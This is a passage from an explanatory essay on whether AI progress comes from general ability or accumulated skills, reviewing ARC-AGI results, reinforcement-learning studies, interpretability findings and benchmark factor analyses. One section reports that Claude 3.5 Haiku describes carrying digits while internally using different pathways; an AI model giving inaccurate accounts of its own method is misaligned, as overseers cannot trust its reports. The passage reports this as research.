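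ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules or steps. A typical puzzle takes a person five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The screen is a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the controls are a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected two games as too similar if one program could win both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. This is a practical version of measuring novelty by Kolmogorov complexity.

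The scores on each test rose faster than on the one before:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early result | 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Intermediate result | 55.5% (2024 contest) | 54% (late 2025) | 30.2% (July 2026) |
| Best result by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The columns mix contest results from small systems that had to run offline with results from the largest commercial models. The small systems have caught up a good deal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%.

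#### Practice on similar puzzles

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, and this remained the usual approach for three years. In 2024 the best entries switched to *test-time training*, in which a program briefly retrains a copy of its network on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. According to ARC Prize (2024), that year's contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at very high cost. OpenAI had trained it on about three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the Foundation had no version without that training to compare it with.

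By 2025 the Foundation believed that commercial models had seen a great deal of ARC material. The files represent each colour by a digit, and the testers give the model only the digits. Yet while solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colours to digits, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so it must have learned the code in training. Chollet and colleagues conclude that practice on similar puzzles helps models with the test, but say they cannot tell how much it helps or whether the developers intended it.

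Some ARC puzzles can be solved without practice on other puzzles. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC starts each puzzle with a tiny random network and trains it only on that puzzle, to find the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. By contrast, the winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest relied heavily on artificially generated practice puzzles.

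Comparing models across the three tests gives another hint. In ARC Prize's *Results*, two models that are almost level on the grid puzzles are far apart on the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to discover new rules, we would expect these two models to score closer together on the games. The gap fits the view that a model can do well on grid puzzles by practising them. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because a player that needs five times as many moves as a person gets only 4%, and the testing software may also have favoured one of the models. Still, these two effects seem unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

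#### The six-month rise on ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation tried to rule out practice by making the private games different from the 25 public ones. It also kept systems built especially for the games off its official ranking. In an early experiment that showed the need for this rule, researchers looked at only three of the games while writing a *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a game. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but stayed at 0% on another.

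Two months after the launch, the best commercial models had made no progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test in September.

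Part of the early failure came from the official harness rather than the models' reasoning. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the notes the model chose to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had previously got past that game's first level. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further and had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% this way with no additional training, though on the easier public games.

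The Foundation now reports both set-ups. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort have an odd feature:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra could keep its reasoning, the amount of effort hardly mattered. On unfamiliar games, it mostly needed to remember what it had already worked out rather than think harder, though the standard results alone might suggest otherwise. The difference between the two set-ups persists in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it keeps its reasoning and 70.3% on the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

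Memory settings do not account for the whole rise, since the standard score also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected that models would still need more trial and error than people even once the models could win. Brute force would not produce this result, and neither would stored solutions, because the games were private.

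The remaining doubt is that a developer could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model on all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a form of overfitting that the official ranking tries to discount, but the Foundation can only inspect a harness, not what a company did in training. If a developer did train models this way, they learned a method of investigating small games that carries over to games they weren't trained on. That is convergence within small games, which is broader than anything the grid puzzles demonstrated, but is still limited to games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

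### Combining skills

An unfamiliar task may also consist of familiar parts. *Skill-Mix*, from 2023, picks several skills at random from a list of about 100, picks a topic, and asks a model for a few sentences that use all the skills. For example, it might ask for three sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, an example of self-serving bias and a valid deduction. GPT-4 could often combine five skills, while most other models of the time failed at three or four. Since few of the possible combinations can have appeared in the training text, GPT-4 must have produced some that it had not seen in training.

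The follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained smaller models on GPT-4's texts that combined two or three skills. The models became better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the training, so they had learned something about combining skills in general. The test is easier than most real work in that the prompt lists the skills to use. Language models also did most of the marking, and they may too readily count a skill as present.

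In mathematics, the solver usually has to work out which skills apply. Yiyou Sun and colleagues built the OMEGA benchmark in 2025 to separate three ways a new problem can differ from practice problems. It may be a larger version of the same problem, require two methods that the model learned separately, or require a new approach because the familiar one no longer works. A classic puzzle, not taken from OMEGA, illustrates the third kind. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the other 62 squares with dominoes. Trying arrangements one by one never produces a solution and doesn't explain why. The explanation is that each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work.

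Sun's team used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen family on problems whose answers a program can check. The training helped a lot on larger versions of the same problems, much less on problems that combined methods, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new approach. The accumulation hypothesis predicts this ordering. However, the experiment used small models and a modest amount of training. OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture makes it hard to argue that language models in general cannot find new approaches, although nobody outside the company knows what that model was trained on.

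#### Two known functions, one new one

Researchers can know which skills a model has practised if they invent the skills themselves. Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues did this later in 2025. They made up functions that alter a string of letters, for example by reversing it or repeating part of it, and gave them meaningless names. They taught a small Llama model what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that apply one function to the result of another, written f(g(x)).

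The model learned to solve such problems with pairs of functions it had never practised together. It also improved on chains of three or more functions, though the longest chains remained hard. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not produce this ability, so the model needed some practice at combining functions. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not produce it either, so the training method also mattered.

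The skill also carried over to a different task, a number game in which the player must reach a target by arithmetic. The model needed to know the new task's basic operations but did not need practice combining them. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of transfer in a language model, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen of these functions. To get that control, they used simple functions and problems that specified which ones to apply and in what order. OMEGA's problems do not specify this, which may be why the models tested on it combined methods less successfully.

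### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is behind most of the progress in reasoning since 2024. Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it choose better among those it already has. They compared models before and after such training by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

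1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Trained models did better on the first attempt. But as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models usually caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones. Two invented models show how that can happen. The original model has a 5% chance on every problem, while the trained one always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts allowed | Original model | Trained model |
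|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Later that year, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du reported evidence supporting this conclusion. Without further training, they changed how an ordinary model chooses among its possible answers so that it strongly favoured those to which it already assigned high probability. On several tests, it did about as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning.

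Critics of the measure point out that many mathematics problems have a short numerical answer, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. But Yue's team had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that the original models had produced valid solutions to hard problems, so lucky guesses do not fully explain the original models' success.

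Others think the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider variety of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained one succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Yuan's results on invented functions were similar. On the longer chains, the trained model's advantage grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue's team had found that it shrank.

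The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because whether training selects an ability or creates one depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could solve any problem. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, which in practice means it cannot solve it. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. The model can then do something new for the user, even though training has only improved its selection at each step.

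For the same reason, finding only selection would not show that progress is accumulation. That depends on whether a habit that training strengthens in one place, such as checking a result before going on, also becomes stronger elsewhere.

#### From mathematics to other work

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not improve correspondingly on the other tasks, and some got worse at them.

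The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to identify the cause, so they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate written solutions, and the other learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but the one trained on written solutions lost some of its ability on tasks that require little reasoning. The other kept its general abilities and improved on several kinds of task outside mathematics.

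The imitator's losses might come from copying the unfamiliar style of a different model, and not from imitation as such. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, supports this explanation. Across its experiments, models forgot more when training moved their answers further from the ones they would have given before. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because a model that learns from its own attempts usually changes its answers only slightly. When the researchers constructed examples for imitation that kept this change small, imitation caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

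## What the inside of trained networks shows

Researchers can learn how a SAT solver works by reading its code, but a trained network's procedure is hidden in millions or billions of weights that nobody chose individually. They recover parts of this procedure by reading the network's internal activity and then changing it.

A network processes its input in layers of *neurons*, which calculate new numbers from those of earlier layers. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers fit a *probe*, a simple formula that tries to predict some fact from them, such as which piece stands on a chess square. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers disable part of the network or use *activation patching*, which replaces that part's activity with activity recorded on a different input. Suppose a model is working on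 226 − 68 and a researcher gives one layer the activity it had on 21 + 17. If the answer moves from 158 towards 38, that layer helps determine the result.

### From memorised sums to a procedure

The clearest case of networks replacing stored examples with a procedure comes from small networks trained on artificial problems. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that such a network could go from chance to perfect performance on unseen problems long after it had memorised its training problems. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

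Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside. Their main network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It ended up with this procedure for adding *a* and *b*:

1. Place each number on a circle. For a chosen whole number *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
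2. Combine the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Going past a full turn takes care of subtracting 113.
3. For every possible answer *c*, calculate cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. Repeat with several values of *k*, add up the results and choose the highest total.

The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single value barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

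When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five components from the output, the network's error rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell. They could then follow the procedure's growth by testing, throughout training, how well the network did with only these components and how well it did without them:

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen pairs |
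|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric procedure develops | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly perfect |

The network had already built the procedure before the sudden improvement. For about 8,000 passes, the change didn't show in either the training score or the test score, so a network can be converging even while its score on cases it wasn't trained on stays flat.

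The change depended on *weight decay*, a part of training that keeps shrinking the network's weights. This favoured the procedure, which needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on training and unseen pairs improved together, without the delay.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings develop different internal circuits, and proposes one abstract algorithm that these circuits share. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the circular representation back to the random starting weights through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies patterns that start with an advantage. Both papers study small networks on a problem with one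 simple rule, whereas a language model has to learn thousands of things at once, mostly from text unrelated to arithmetic.

### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for an addition procedure in four language models and found a collection of partial rules. They focused on Llama3-8B, which had learned arithmetic from ordinary training text. Using patching, they found that a few components copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, where the later layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

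Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. As an invented example, three such rules could together solve 226 − 68. One favours answers from 150 to 180, another answers from 140 to 165, and the third answers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this general kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

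When the researchers turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, turning off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while turning off randomly chosen important neurons did much less harm. The rules therefore cause the correct answers, and several rules contribute to each answer.

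Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The model made mistakes because its rules supported the correct answer too weakly, not because it lacked rules for those problems, as a lookup table might lack an entry.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and found that the rules developed gradually during training. The rules accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest version that was good at it, and no better procedure replaced them. Models may rely on such rules partly because of how they receive numbers. Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, so it cannot simply line up the digits. The experiments also required models to answer without writing out any steps. A model that can write out each step could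 follow long multiplication even if it uses partial rules for each small calculation.

#### One addition rule, many uses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features led to an answer. They then tested the explanation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

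To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

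The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active outside arithmetic exercises, in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic references. The model uses it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the model uses the sum as an intermediate step to reach 27.

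The model uses a shared rule for at least part of the addition it does in citations and astronomy, rather than a separate rule for each. It still has to recognise that a citation calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does that in such varied settings.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some factual questions using steps that other questions share. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. A memorised answer to the whole question would not have changed. But the model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step and contributed to the answer, so one response can come from both a memorised association and a chain of reasoning.

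The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. These examples establish that a large model can reuse and chain its rules, but a forecaster can't infer from them how much of the model's work depends on doing so.

### When partial rules generalise

A bag of heuristics does not prove the accumulation hypothesis, because a heuristic need not be a special case. A rule about last digits, for example, contributes to every sum but cannot solve any class of sums alone. Adding such rules together can therefore produce a procedure that works on problems nobody prepared in advance.

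There are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers whose result is at most 1,000. A system could solve all of them exactly with 339 rules about remainders. For example, if the first number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and the second leaves remainder 5, their sum leaves remainder 1. The system would need 49 such rules for division by 7, 121 for division by 11 and 169 for division by 13. No single rule gives the answer, but every number from 0 to 1,000 has a different combination of the three remainders, so the rules together determine each sum.

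The rules also need few examples. After 2,000 random sums, the chance that all 339 cases have appeared is above 99%. A lookup table built from the same examples would cover at most 0.4% of all possible sums. This advantage depends on the system starting with the right remainders and a method for combining them, whereas a real network has to learn both.

The collection also fails when a total exceeds 1,000. The numbers 1,100 and 99 differ by 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13, so they leave the same remainders when divided by 7, 11 and 13. The system therefore answers 99 when asked for 600 + 500. It is correct on every sum that totals 1,000 or less, including hundreds of thousands it has never seen.

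The trigonometric procedure has much the same structure. Each of its five components leaves several answers almost tied, but adding the components together identifies the right one. Researchers call it an algorithm because they can describe it briefly, whereas nobody has found a brief description of Llama's rules. A brief description lets researchers predict where a procedure will fail, but partial rules can generalise without one. Whether they do depends on how widely each rule applies, whether several rules apply to the same case, and whether their errors cancel out.

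### The board inside an Othello network

Board games let researchers test whether a network trained to predict sequences also builds a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation that produces them. In Othello, players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour. A network called Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the board or the rules, yet probes could read the state of the board from its activity. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that even a very simple probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Changing this internal board also changed which moves the network predicted, so the network was using it.

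The network seems to calculate the state of the board with many local rules. The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. For 75% of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, the report found neurons in three of the eight layers that detected the pattern, or a small group containing it, almost perfectly. The network's first choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves, but an ordinary program that follows the rules never makes an illegal move.

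Commenters on the report questioned whether the network could have done anything tidier. A person can replay the game move by move, which takes up to 60 steps, but this network has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks at once. One commenter pointed out that a conventional algorithm would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if all its steps ran in parallel. On this view, the better test is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

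Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks could apply what they had learned about the board to new tasks. When they retrained one to output the full board, it often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had recovered only "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This incomplete world model still helped with new questions. A transformer trained first on legal moves was 95.6% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

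### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues found less transfer in a network trained on planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them.

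The researchers then gave the network some examples of the force and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They used a program that searches for formulas to describe what the network had learned, and got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which ignores distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

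In a smaller test, three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were also poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied, which is the same difficulty as choosing the right skill for an unlabelled problem.

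*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own initially random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions were at first as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal map was too imprecise to give the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity.

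Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, on a simpler problem with one planet. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see. The figures show how well a probe could read each quantity, with 1 being perfect:

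| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network given 100 positions fitted an ellipse to them and extended it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton, while the one given only two calculated the force. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so a higher score did not show that a network had learned the deeper law.

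Fitting an ellipse is also a procedure that works on cases the network was not prepared for, since it applies to any single planet orbiting a sun. It would fail if a second large body pulled the planet off its ellipse, whereas Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to handle such unfamiliar conditions better, but they present this as speculation. Vafa's experiment is good evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network had no general procedure, because the researchers were looking for a particular one.

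### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have found evidence of a recognisable procedure in a chess network built to play well rather than for study. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, with its external search turned off. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since those were most likely to require looking ahead.

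Leela's chess network keeps separate activity for each square, so researchers can look for future moves inside it. In puzzles where Leela moves, the opponent replies and Leela moves again, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move. On average, it lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

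The researchers also found a component that often passes this information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers, could cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

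Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network had solved, so they did not establish how reliably it looks ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it got wrong. They read out the network's preferred move after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. Looking ahead still worked in these positions, but 87% of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from favouring safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

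The preference for safety is a sensible general rule, because giving up a piece usually loses the game. Here it overrode a more reliable procedure in the same network. Anyone who tested only Leela's moves could have concluded that it had failed to find the winning line, even though it had found the right move a few layers earlier.

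## Scores across many tasks and results in real work

Few outsiders can examine a commercial model's internals, so most forecasts rest on test scores. These scores tend to rise together, and a model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at coding, science questions and reading. One possible reason is that a single general ability underlies all the scores, as the convergence hypothesis would suggest.

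### A common factor

Researchers can often summarise a model's many scores in one number. Here is an invented example with four models and three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 | 36 | −24 |
| B | 38 | 46 | 52 | −8 |
| C | 54 | 62 | 68 | +8 |
| D | 78 | 70 | 84 | +24 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 60 | |

A model's common factor here is how far its average score is above or below the average of all four models. Adding the factor to a test's average predicts the model's score on that test. For model A in mathematics, this gives 50 − 24 = 26, and its actual score is 30. No prediction in the table is off by more than 4 points.

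To measure the fit, statisticians square each score's distance from its test's average and add up the squares, which gives 3,968. The squared prediction errors add up to 128, so the common factor explains 97% of the variation. With real data, researchers use *principal component analysis*, which also gives each test its own weight, chosen so that the weights together explain the most variation.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this for dozens of public language models in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). One factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores on standard tests, and three factors explained about 97%. Those models are now old, but *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, also reported a strong common factor. The next-largest pattern in that analysis distinguished Anthropic's Claude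 models, which did relatively well as agents and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI merges many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, then finds the values that best fit the known scores under the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

On a test with *D* = 150 and *s* = 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 174 should score 92%. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

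| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two values come from Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so a rising index isn't evidence that one exists.

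### Broader training as a rival explanation

Psychologists once had a similar argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general intelligence explained the pattern. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if the mind had many separate small abilities and each test drew on a random sample of them. Dhar and colleagues trace today's disagreements about intelligence in AI to this controversy.

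With AI, an even simpler process could produce a common factor. Suppose three companies sell lookup tables of exam answers in five subjects. The table from the company that spent the least covers 30% of the questions in every subject, the next covers 60%, and the table from the company that spent the most covers 90%. A single factor, which measures how much each company spent, would explain all the variation in the tables' scores, even though having the history answers doesn't help a table answer chemistry questions.

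Real developers also put more resources into every subject at once. A larger model usually trains on more text of more kinds, and its developers then add practice problems in many fields. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better recipes, meaning training methods and network designs. They trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

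That fits the rival explanation, since much of the progress came from the models' training data. However, models can also learn a more general skill from better data, just as a student can learn more from a good textbook than from a longer list of answers. The experiment also used little computing power by current standards, and its ten tests were fairly easy.

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure how broadly a model performs and need not assume any hidden trait behind its performance. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a model for known tasks. A forecaster still has to know why the scores rise together. If one ability drives them, performance on a task that developers neglect should rise with the rest, but if broad training drives them, it should fall behind.

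One of Epoch AI's comparisons comes close to testing this. Progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The accumulation hypothesis predicts this pattern, but one unusual test is weak evidence for it.

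The speed-up also happened at different times in different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but at different times. If so, the speed-up reflects the spread of a general method, and whether that method produces general systems depends on the kind of transfer that Huan's team tested.

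### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year for software tasks from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Its confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

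Special-case repairs could produce this kind of growth. Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. It completes a task of length *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), so its 50% horizon is 0.693/λ. At one mistake every ten hours, the horizon is 6.9 hours. If developers fix the causes of half the mistakes, the horizon doubles to 13.9 hours, whether or not the fixes carry over to new situations. For the horizon to keep doubling steadily, developers would have to keep halving the rate of mistakes, which would take more and more repairs if many of the causes are rare.

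Under the same formula, the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is less than a fifth as long. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for the model than others that take people equally long. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes capabilities as "jagged", citing models that answer expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

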